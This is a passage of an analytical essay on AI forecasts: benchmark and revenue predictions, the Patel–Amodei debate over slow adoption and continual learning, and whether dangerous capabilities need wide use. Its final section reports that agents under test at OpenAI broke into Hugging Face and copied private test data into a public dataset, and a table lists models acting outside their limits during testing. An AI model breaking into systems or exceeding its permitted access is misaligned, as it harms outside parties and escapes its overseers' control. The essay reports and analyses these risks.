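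This is weaker support for Patel's view than it appears, because the "economic indicators" were measures such as the market value of certain technology companies and the weight of information technology in the S&P 500 stock index. None of them measured productivity, output or employment. Technology shares fell in 2022 when interest rates rose, and forecasters who failed to predict that could still have been right about AI.

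Most of the questions also closed before or soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the results describe an earlier period. About 30 percent of the crowd's final forecasts did no better than spreading the probability evenly over the whole range. Prieto warns that nobody else had thoroughly checked the results, and mentions a 2021 analysis that found weak evidence of the opposite bias, toward expecting too much progress.

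### Later forecasts of test scores

The evidence that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks has grown since then. In 2022, 169 experts and *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments) took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the average probabilities they assigned to four results that AI systems later achieved.

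| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Giving a low probability to one result that then happened wouldn't be much of an error, but doing so for all four is harder to excuse. If the results were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about 1 in 500. The results weren't independent, because a general improvement in language models raises every score, but the superforecasters clearly expected less improvement than there was.

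These forecasters overestimated progress in two green technologies, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture 0.32 million tons a year by then, and experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps people underestimate software and overestimate anything that has to be physically built. That would matter for forecasts of how AI spreads, but two technologies are too few to establish it.

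*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar result from contests that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated benchmark scores. Machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved by the second year, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

More recent forecasts have gone out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry, policy researchers and superforecasters. In late 2025, the panel's median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14 percent of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, in 2026, and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey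 closed, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

The forecast was too low, but by less than the apparent five years of progress in a few weeks suggests. The test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33 percent means GPT-5.2 solved five. One reader pointed out that four earlier models had each solved one problem and had solved three different ones between them. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two to the problems that some model could already solve. The score is also a rough measure of ability, because a model with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 62 percent could plausibly have solved five.

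In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that a model would be able to complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. Before the survey closed, METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes (Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026)). Models had made almost all of the progress the panel expected for the year with more than seven months left.

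### Benchmarks and revenue from the same forecasters

A survey by the AI Digest, a website about AI progress, allows a fairer comparison because the same 421 people forecast both capability and commercial success. They made their forecasts around the end of 2024, looking one year ahead. Epoch AI analyzed the results.

| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
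| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 55.0%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2.0%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
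| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The two cells with a second number show the effect of o3, an OpenAI model whose results came out while the survey was open. The organizers took several weeks to update the reference figures, so some respondents may have based their answers on the older, lower ones.

Two benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. The largest miss was on Cybench, a hacking test, where the forecast was too low. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on it for fear of scrutiny. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, and these respondents had expected companies to train hard for that benchmark because it features in so many product announcements.

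The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its own models were. Respondents gave a 60 percent chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65 percent chance that the rating of how well models can act on their own would rise, and both did. They gave only a 30 percent chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high, because many doubted that models could give meaningful help to people with only basic training. That rating also rose, which was an upward surprise about a dangerous capability, though OpenAI's ratings are weaker evidence than a test score because they are a company's judgment about its own products.

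Revenue surprised the respondents most, reaching nearly double their forecast, even though this group was unusually optimistic about AI progress. Half of them expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

Part of the error came from the survey, which gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion that used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone were at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion. The old baseline therefore explains about $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion gap. The remaining $8.6 billion arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold, which hardly anyone expected.

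Some respondents may have forecast revenue for the whole year instead of the annualized rate at the end of the year, which would also have made their answers too low. Epoch AI doubts that many did. Of 33 written explanations, nine referred to annualized revenue, only two clearly referred to the full year, and the rest were vague.

Respondents were wrong in the other direction about public concern. Some had expected job losses and safety worries to draw much more attention than they did. This error suggests that people who follow AI closely overestimate how much everyone else will notice it, though public opinion is not a measure of adoption or economic effect.

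### A scenario that was too fast on coding and too slow on revenue

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, has AI take over AI research during 2027. Its capability forecasts were far above those of most experts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) estimates that the quantities forecast in the scenario were changing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace.

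Capability fell short of the scenario's forecast, while revenue slightly exceeded it. The scenario predicted that models would improve from 72 percent to 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion at the end of the year, compared with the predicted $18 billion.

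Progress on time horizons was 1.04 times the pace of a central forecast from the project's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the project had published, which contained an error. The 65 percent total averages across categories. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75 percent, because seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

The least certain item is how much AI speeds up research at AI companies. A writer at the newsletter Second Thoughts took the project's grading to mean that this speedup was 17 percent of what *AI 2027* had predicted. Kokotajlo replied that the project had since lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025, so the trend started from a lower point but was about as steep as he had expected. Outsiders can't observe this speedup directly, so the grade compares one of the project's estimates with another.

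Kokotajlo also said that revenue had by then moved further ahead of the scenario. The valuation of the leading companies had been well behind the scenario but was about on schedule by spring 2026. In an August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project estimated the overall pace at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's.

### Adoption forecasts that are still open

A few customers provide most AI revenue, so a forecast of how many people use AI, or for how much of their work, would be a better test of adoption than a revenue forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute said when it launched the expert panel in 2025 that several questions would resolve by the end of the year. But the adoption forecasts it highlighted were for 2030 or later, and its reports on the panel's fourth and eighth surveys compare only benchmark forecasts with outcomes.

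The panel's median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18 percent of American work hours in 2030, up from about 4.1 percent in November 2024. The public predicted 10 percent. Experts also expected driverless cars to provide 20 percent of rideshare trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27 percent, while superforecasters expected 8 percent.

The first of these forecasts can be partly checked already. A steady rise from 4.1 to 18 percent would have reached roughly 5 percent in August 2025 if adoption grew at a constant percentage rate, or 6 percent if it grew by a constant number of percentage points each year. The St. Louis Fed's figure for that month was 5.7 percent. If the two measurements are comparable, adoption was close to the rapid growth the experts had forecast.

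The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected a much lower share, 10.1 percent of work hours in 2030. If the actual share kept rising by about 2 percentage points a year, as it did between November 2024 and August 2025, it would pass that level in 2027. Adoption could therefore exceed one group of experts' forecast while matching another's.

One forecast of adoption can already be checked, the six-month forecast that American firms gave the Census Bureau. It was accurate, but it was easy to make, because six months is a short time and the firms were partly reporting their own plans.

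### Asking about the economy one scenario at a time

A forecaster who predicts that AI will add little to growth may expect weak models, or may expect capable models to have little effect. Karger and colleagues designed a survey to separate these two views. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public about the American economy. They asked first for forecasts that took everything into account, then for forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI by 2030.

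In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. AI counted as capable of a task only if it could do it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. According to the instructions, the scenarios described what AI could do, and regulation or the difficulty of integrating it might delay its use.

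The table gives the median forecasts of annual GDP growth. Growth over the five years to 2025 averaged 2.4 percent.

| Group | 2025–2029, all considered | 2025–2029, rapid progress | 2045–2049, all considered | 2045–2049, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

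For the years to 2029, economists expected growth of 2.0 percent in the slow scenario and 2.6 percent in the moderate one. On average, they gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Weighting the three growth rates by these probabilities gives almost exactly 2.5 percent, so the answers are consistent with each other.

Even if machines could outperform people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth to rise by less than a percentage point. Economists most often attributed this to slow and uneven diffusion, and many cited electricity and the personal computer. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have kept their forecasts close to past growth rates.

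To measure what economists disagree about, Karger and colleagues split up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how spread out they are. If you repeatedly drew a scenario at random according to the probabilities, then an economist, and then a growth rate from the range that economist considers possible in that scenario, the growth rates would vary for four reasons. For GDP growth in the years to 2029, each reason accounts for the following share of the variance.

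| | Each economist's own uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| Growth within a given scenario | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Differences between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from each economist's own stated uncertainty. Disagreement between economists accounts for 16.4 percentage points, of which 16.1 come from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow at a given level of AI capability and only 0.3 from disagreement about how capable AI will be. The gap is even larger for the share of adults in the labor force in 2050, at 39.7 points against 0.2.

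A quarter of the economists gave rapid progress a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and a quarter gave it 20 percent or more. At the median growth rates, moving from 6.7 to 20 percent raises expected growth by only 0.13 percentage points. But among economists assuming moderate progress, the middle half of growth forecasts ranged from 2.2 to 3.0 percent, a spread of 0.8 percentage points.

The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios into one, so disagreement about which of the two will happen counts as disagreement within a scenario. Based on the median growth rates and average probabilities, separating them would raise the share of variance due to differences between scenarios from about 5 percent to between 8 and 9 percent. That would narrow the contrast somewhat but not reverse it.

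The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that people disagree about the economy mainly because they disagree about future AI. Each claim may be true of different people, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include those who expect the most extreme progress. Two economists could also choose the same scenario but imagine different capabilities, one expecting excellent software and clumsy robots and the other expecting both to work well. Their disagreement about growth would then partly be about capability. This probably explains only a little of the result, because the written explanations suggest that respondents who departed from the scenario descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks than in robotics.

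Nobody can score these forecasts before 2030, but their design will then reveal errors that an ordinary forecast would hide. Suppose rapid progress happens and growth averages 2.5 percent. The economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent would be right, but only because two errors canceled out. They would have underestimated capability, since they gave rapid progress only a 14 percent chance, and overestimated its economic effect, since they expected 3.3 percent growth if it happened.

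### Do capability surprises run up and adoption surprises down?

Patel's claim and the popular version of it are only partly supported. Most forecasts of benchmark scores were about right or too low, but forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were clearly too high. Revenue was far above one forecast and slightly above another, and the one short-term forecast of firms' adoption was accurate. The best evidence that economic outcomes fell short of forecasts comes from the Metaculus tournament, but the bias there was small and the questions were largely about share prices. Almost no forecasts of productivity, wages or employment can be scored yet, so it is too early to say that AI's broad economic effects have fallen short of what forecasters expected.

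It is also unclear whether people have become better at predicting benchmarks. The forecasts from 2022 were much too low, and the AI Digest's were mostly close. But the AI Digest recruited its respondents through its newsletter and social media, and they expected fast progress. The expert panel is more mixed, and its forecasts were still too low in late 2025.

The direction of a surprise depends on whose forecast one uses. In December 2024 Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. The median expert on the panel expected white-collar employment to grow by 2 percent by 2030. If white-collar employment stays flat, it will be lower than the median expert expected, but AI will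 have had much less effect than anyone who planned for Amodei's figure expected.

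## Could slow adoption show that the capabilities are missing?

Economists who expect little extra growth even from very capable AI mostly give slow adoption as the reason. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025) calls this explanation "cope", slang for a comforting excuse, because he thinks it hides what the models can't do. He argues that firms outside software get little value from language models because the models can't do most of their work, and he takes AI companies' low revenue as evidence of this.

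### Hiring a model instead of a person

Companies hire people all the time, although it is slow and risky. An employer can't easily tell good applicants from bad ones, and a bad hire is expensive. Patel argues that a human-level AI worker would be much easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes and pick up what the company's other AI workers had learned. A company that had vetted one copy could start as many more as it liked. Patel thinks that if AI companies were selling such workers, their customers would be spending trillions of dollars a year. Customers spend far less, so he concludes that the models are not yet human-level workers.

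Patel quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who compares advanced AI with skilled, experienced and entrepreneurial immigrants. Such people join an economy at once because they look for openings themselves and learn what they need. This comparison suggests that adopting AI will take months, rather than the decades that the electric motor took. It somewhat overstates how quickly immigrants can start work, since a foreign doctor may spend years requalifying, and licensing rules could delay an AI doctor in the same way. Even so, requalifying takes far less time than the thirty years factories needed to adopt electricity.

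In *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI*, Byrnes (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can do on its own what ambitious human adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills. He says AGI doesn't exist yet but would spread quickly once it did. Patel uses the same claim to argue that nobody has built AGI, since nothing has spread that quickly. The logic is valid, but it only rules out a general substitute for a human worker.

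### Learning on the job

Patel thinks language models lack the ability to learn on the job, which AI researchers call *continual learning*. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) describes spending more than a hundred hours trying to get them to help produce his podcast. He asked them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and write essays with him passage by passage. He rated their work five out of ten, but his main complaint was that it never improved. A model would pick up his style after he corrected a few paragraphs, then lose it when the session ended.

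He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after the first mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. Longer instructions to the model didn't solve the problem for him. He also doubts that summaries of past sessions would work well outside programming, since much of what an editor learns is hard to put into words.

Special training for each task could fill some of these gaps, but it often wouldn't be worth the effort. Patel describes a biologist who had to decide whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a model could easily be trained to do that. Patel answers that the training would have to suit the way her laboratory prepares its slides, and that tomorrow she will have a different small task. People are valuable because nobody has to build a training program for each task they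 do.

By February 2026, Patel rated the models seven out of ten at choosing clips, but he still hired people to do it. The models had improved at the task without replacing anyone, which fits his diagnosis, although this is the experience of one small business.

Low revenue could also reflect how value is created in knowledge work. Patel points out that a few people produce a disproportionate share of the value, and in some jobs one weak contribution spoils the whole product. A model that matched the median worker would then be worth much less than its test scores suggest, but its value could jump once it matched the best workers.

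### How large is the revenue gap?

Patel writes that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that AI companies' revenue is "4 orders of magnitude off", or ten thousand times smaller. The table compares AI revenue with three wage totals to test this claim. The highest total, $50 trillion, is his own figure for the wages of all workers, so it is too high for knowledge workers alone. For the end of 2025, the table uses the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which was $30.4 billion. For autumn 2026, it adds OpenAI's run rate of about $50 billion to SemiAnalysis's estimate of $74 billion for Anthropic.

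| Annual wages | Wages ÷ revenue, end of 2025 ($30.4 billion) | Wages ÷ revenue, autumn 2026 ($124 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $10 trillion | 330 (2.5 orders of magnitude) | 81 (1.9 orders) |
| $30 trillion | 990 (3.0 orders) | 240 (2.4 orders) |
| $50 trillion | 1,640 (3.2 orders) | 400 (2.6 orders) |

When Patel wrote, the gap between revenue and wages was about three orders of magnitude. His figure of four would have required wages of $304 trillion, far more than the world's entire output. It would have been about right in 2024, when revenue was around $5 billion, if measured against the wages of all workers. By autumn 2026, the gap was between two and three orders of magnitude for every wage total except the lowest.

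A 240-fold gap is still enormous, so the correction doesn't undermine his argument. But the ratio doesn't measure how much work AI does. If an AI system does a job for a tenth of the human wage, replacing $1 trillion of wages brings in only $100 billion. At that price, $124 billion of revenue would correspond to $1.24 trillion of human work, or about 4 percent of the $30 trillion. Competition between AI companies pushes prices down, so their revenue could stay far below total wages even if the models could do everything.

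Patel also expects that by 2030 AI companies will have made significant progress on continual learning and will earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but won't have automated all knowledge work. Their revenue is well ahead of a gradual path to that figure. Even if it grew by only 20 percent a year from autumn 2026, it would pass $200 billion in mid-2029. If revenue reaches that level before models can learn on the job, the lack of that ability will have held it back less than he thought. That wouldn't settle his claim that earning trillions requires further abilities.

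### Fast adoption that isn't instant

Patel put his argument to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei replied that AI will spread much faster than earlier technologies, "but not infinitely fast". He gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A single developer can start using it almost immediately, but in a large company it has to pass legal, security and compliance checks. Someone also has to persuade executives that it is worth, say, $50 million, and then plan its rollout to 3,000 developers. He said new companies adopt such a tool many months before a large food business does, even though both can buy the same model.

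That comparison is good evidence that barriers to adoption are real, because the model is the same and only the customers differ. But it supports a delay of months, and Amodei thinks the delay could be longer. He thinks his "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI at the level of Nobel Prize winners, could exist for one or two years before it earned trillions. He allows that it could take five years, but he is skeptical.

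Amodei thinks revenue from a very capable AI product might grow threefold to tenfold each year. At those rates, revenue would take between 2.4 and 5 years to grow 240-fold, so a delay of a few years could account for the whole gap if growth stayed that fast. But no company has sustained such growth from so high a starting point, and Amodei himself expected Anthropic's growth to slow in 2026.

Past revenue growth can't show who is right, because the models improved while revenue rose. Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025. Amodei reads this as fast diffusion. Patel could equally say that customers bought more each year because the models could do more.

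Anthropic's spending doesn't settle the question either. Patel asked why the company doesn't buy as much computing power as it can if it expects such valuable AI within a year or two. Amodei answered that it has to order data centers one or two years ahead, and that being a year too optimistic about revenue could bankrupt it. This shows that he plans for delays, but a company that privately doubted its capability forecasts would be just as cautious.

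Patel and Amodei disagree less about present models than the word "cope" suggests. Patel said that some people think we would basically be at AGI if it weren't for diffusion, and Amodei said he didn't believe that. Amodei also said that everyone in Washington would know if the country of geniuses existed, which is close to Patel's inference from low adoption.

Amodei and Patel disagree about what it will take to earn trillions. Amodei thinks broad training, plus what a model can learn from the text in front of it, is probably enough. He says models do learn from a million tokens of text, though a little less well than a person would. Reading that much takes a person roughly 50 hours (at 250 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token). A new editor working full-time puts in about 1,000 hours in six months, which at the same rate is around 20 million tokens of reading. Amodei considers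 longer inputs an engineering problem, but Patel replies that users find models get worse with very long inputs.

### What if progress stopped?

One way to separate the two explanations is to imagine that nobody ever trains a better model. Any later increase in useful work would then come from people learning to use existing models and building better software around them.

Patel discussed this case in June 2025. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, had said on Patel's podcast that white-collar tasks are so valuable, and data on them so easy to collect, that we should expect them to be automated within five years even if progress on the underlying methods stalled. Patel disagreed and estimated that less than 25 percent of white-collar jobs would be lost.

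Adoption could still be far behind capabilities even if the figure is "less than 25 percent." If the models of 2025 could eventually replace just 5 percent of knowledge work, which pays $30 trillion a year in wages, they would be doing work worth $1.5 trillion a year. That is about fifty times what AI companies were earning at the end of 2025. Lower prices for AI labor would explain part of the difference, and slow adoption would have to explain the rest. Patel can therefore be right that the models fall far short of a human worker even if most of their present value goes unused.

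A model can also be extremely good at some tasks without replacing anyone. If it does nineteen of the twenty tasks in a job but a person is still needed for the last one, the employer still pays a salary. The employee may produce more, as radiologists with good software might, but the money Patel is looking for doesn't move from wages to AI companies until the model can take over the whole job or the employer divides the work differently. Revenue could therefore be low whether models can do a few of a job's tasks or nearly all of them. The Remote Labor Index is more direct evidence about what is missing. By July 2026, the best agent had completed about 16 percent of its freelance projects to a professional standard.

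### How far should the evidence move a belief?

Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Let *H* be the hypothesis that current models can do most remote work, and *E* a piece of evidence. Then

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

As an illustration, suppose someone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI models are capable, then learns that AI has had no visible effect on national productivity yet. Long delays are normal, so this was likely even if the models are capable, say with probability 0.8. If they aren't, it was nearly certain, say 0.98. The person's estimate falls to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.98), or about 45 percent.

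Suppose the same person instead learns that AI has replaced little human work even where the barriers to using it are low. That would be surprising if the models could do the work, and expected if they couldn't.

| Evidence | Probability if models can do most remote work | Probability if they can't | Belief afterward, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No visible national productivity effect yet | 0.8 | 0.98 | 45% |
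| Little substitution even where barriers are low | 0.2 | 0.9 | 18% |

Only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. Flat productivity barely changes the belief because it is about equally likely under both hypotheses. It would be more informative if it lasted. If productivity were still flat after fifteen years of widely available models, the 0.8 might fall to 0.1, and the belief would drop to about 9 percent.

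The 18 percent depends heavily on the 0.2. Someone who thinks even small, enthusiastic firms take years to reorganize might put that probability at 0.5 and end up at 36 percent. The two pieces of evidence also overlap, since models that can't replace people in easy settings won't transform the whole economy either. Multiplying the two ratios would therefore count much of the same information twice.

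The same rule applies when substitution is found. With the table's numbers, the probability of finding a lot of substitution where barriers are low is 0.8 if the models are capable and 0.1 if they aren't, so finding it would raise the belief that they are capable from 50 to 89 percent. Looking at places with few barriers is therefore more useful than waiting for national statistics. Patel's revenue argument is evidence of intermediate strength, because AI companies' customers range from single programmers, who face few barriers, to banks, which face many.

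### The AI laboratories as a test

The companies that make AI models face some of the lowest barriers to adopting them. Their staff understand the technology, get new models before anyone else and don't need to buy them from a vendor. They also have strong commercial reasons to use whatever works. If slow adoption were the main limit on AI's economic impact, these companies should have replaced much more human work with AI than others have.

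Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared software in May 2026. A September post from Anthropic estimates that Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. People supervised that work. Yet Anthropic reports no sustained doubling of its rate of progress.

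The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of productivity. Patel pointed out to Amodei that compilers, which translate a programmer's text into machine instructions, already write all of the final software in a sense. Amodei agreed and described a series of steps: AI writes 90 percent of the code, then all of it, then does 90 percent of software engineers' present tasks from start to finish, then all of them. Demand for engineers might fall by 90 percent only after that. In February he estimated the total speedup from coding models at 15 to 20 percent, up from perhaps 5 percent six months earlier.

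The newer figure of 26 percent doesn't imply a doubling either. Even if the work Claude leads took no human time and the figure measured a share of working hours, the same staff could do only 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as much. To double their output, AI would have to take over half of the work without slowing the other half. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which extra workers don't supply, so a laboratory that hired twice as many human researchers probably wouldn't make progress twice as fast. The lack of a doubling is therefore weak evidence that Claude lacks the abilities of a researcher.

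The continued need for people is stronger evidence that the capabilities are missing. OpenAI's models reached an 80 percent success rate only on internal research tasks of about 15 minutes, and no procurement process was delaying their use. Some human involvement is a choice, since a careful company would supervise even a capable model. But companies competing this intensely would be unlikely to keep paying people to do work that their own models could do equally well.

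This pattern doesn't match "little substitution" in the table, because AI has replaced most of the typing but only a small part of the research. If we assign the pattern a probability of 0.4 if models can do most remote work and 0.8 if they can't, then observing it lowers the probability that they can from 50 to 33 percent. This supports Patel against anyone who says that today's models could already do most office jobs if companies let them. It doesn't support the view that the models are useless, since the same companies have given them a task that used to take up much of a programmer's day.

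All of these figures come from companies that sell the models. Anthropic notes that it used its own models to rate how much of the research Claude led, and outsiders can't check the ratings. Patel pressed Amodei on METR's early-2025 experiment, in which programmers felt faster with AI but were slower. Amodei said that Anthropic is under too much commercial pressure to fool itself and sees its real productivity every few months, when it launches a model. Patel then asked why the company with the best coding model doesn't pull away from its rivals. Amodei answered that a 5 percent advantage had been too small to notice but was now growing.

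Laboratories are also an unusual place to test AI, because so much of their work is programming. A software project's files record much of what a new employee would have to learn, so a model can read them instead of spending months on the job. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that code is also exceptional because the text is the work itself. For most other jobs, AI companies have only descriptions and advice to train on. Success inside a laboratory is therefore weak evidence that a model would succeed in sales or management. Failure there would be more informative, because a model that can't replace people in the most favorable setting is unlikely to do so elsewhere.

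Reed also argues that slow adoption could be a cause of missing capabilities as well as a sign of them. In his view, models get good at what they practice, and for most work the necessary practice data will come only from using AI in real businesses, where customers reveal what they want. This argument is speculative. Amodei thinks that training on enough different tasks will produce skills that carry over to new ones, as happened with text, and Reed concedes that simulated practice might be enough.

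### A narrow skill is different

Patel's argument concerns everything a good employee does in a year, including learning an employer's preferences and making many small judgments each day. A dangerous skill may require none of this. For example, a model could find and exploit a software flaw without spending six months learning the owner's preferences, and nobody would expect that ability to show up as a share of the world's wages.

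Low substitution is weak evidence that models lack such a skill. The probability that models replace few office workers might be 0.85 if they had the skill and 0.9 if they didn't. By Bayes' rule, someone who began 50 percent confident that models had the skill would be 49 percent confident after seeing low substitution.

Amodei told Patel that AI might have all of its national security and safety implications without continual learning. In June 2025 Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. He also thought it was plausible enough to prepare for that 2028 would bring a misaligned superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, with goals they don't share.

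The argument from low adoption also assumes that a developer would sell a capable system. Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a future type of AI, closer in design to the human brain than language models are, to go from unimpressive to superintelligent in two years or less. He thinks its developers might still be testing it then and might hardly have used it even internally. Adoption would then be close to zero whether or not the danger was near. This depends on his theory about a system nobody has built, and Reed's argument that models need practice in the real world counts against it. But Reed makes an exception for code, which hackers also work with.

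## Can a capability do serious harm before it is widely used?

The American workforce has about 160 million people. If AI let 1,000 average workers double their output, national output would rise by 1,000 ÷ 160,000,000, or about 0.0006 percent. No statistic would show a change that small, since the latest revision to one quarter's productivity growth was 0.7 percentage points, more than a thousand times larger. But if those 1,000 people instead learned how to break into hospital networks from an AI model, they could do enormous damage.

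Productivity statistics average over all workers and tasks, but some harms depend on the most capable model anyone can access and on the few people who use it. A model can also do harm before it has any users, while its developer is still testing it.

Computers did serious harm before they showed up in the productivity figures. In November 1988, sixteen months after Solow's remark, a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a *worm*, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Azhar (2026) writes in *AI doesn’t need a mind to run amok* that the worm infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, within a day. University and defense computers crashed, and some institutions disconnected themselves for days. US productivity growth didn't pick up until about seven years later.

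It took only one person to release Morris's worm. The damage was limited because most businesses and households weren't yet online, so the harm depended on how widely potential victims had adopted networked computers. Slow adoption of AI doesn't offer similar protection today, because someone could use AI to attack the computers of a hospital that has never bought an AI product.

### How much adoption each danger needs

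| Danger | Adoption it needs | Does slow adoption delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| A model acts outside its limits during training or testing | Almost none, since the developer only has to run it | No |
| Cyberattacks, or help with making weapons | A few users | Hardly |
| Automated AI research | One laboratory's internal deployment | Only if the laboratory itself is slow |
| Job losses, or dependence on AI in critical systems | Wide use | Yes |

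For cyberattacks and weapons, the number of people who could use a capability matters more than the number who do. AI as Normal Technology says that people confuse the two when they talk about rapid adoption. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users were using them on any given day. Such low use is a good reason to expect a small economic effect. But 1 percent of the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in October 2025 would still be 8 million people, and many others could have switched to a thinking model if they had wanted to.

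A simple calculation shows how few users it might take. Suppose one person in 100,000 would use a certain model for a serious attack, and the model's users are a random sample of the population. The chance that at least one of *N* users is such a person is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^*N*

With 1,000 users, the chance that at least one is an attacker is about 1 percent. It rises to 63 percent with 100,000 users and 95 percent with 300,000. Yet 300,000 people are less than 0.2 percent of the workforce. Wider use would add more attackers, but the first would probably be among the users long before a business survey detected any adoption.

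Attackers would be more likely than a random sample of people to seek out the model, which makes the danger greater, though a developer that vets its customers would turn some of them away. Restricting access can therefore reduce misuse a great deal. Slow uptake by everyone else reduces it much less, because attackers can use the model before other organizations have reorganized their work around it.

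A harm isn't inevitable just because a few people could cause it. Manipulating elections with AI would take only a small group, and many people had predicted that it would happen soon, but "AI as Normal Technology" pointed out in 2025 that it hadn't.

Automated AI research could do serious harm even if only one company used it. If a laboratory with 5,000 workers of average productivity doubled its output, national output would rise by about 0.003 percent, even if the laboratory used the gain to build much more dangerous models. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that self-improvement in AI would lead to superintelligence, because a better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the system. They concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves such self-improvement.

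### Models that broke out of their tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model with no outside users, which OpenAI had never intended to release. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which people outside OpenAI could already use, played a smaller part and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

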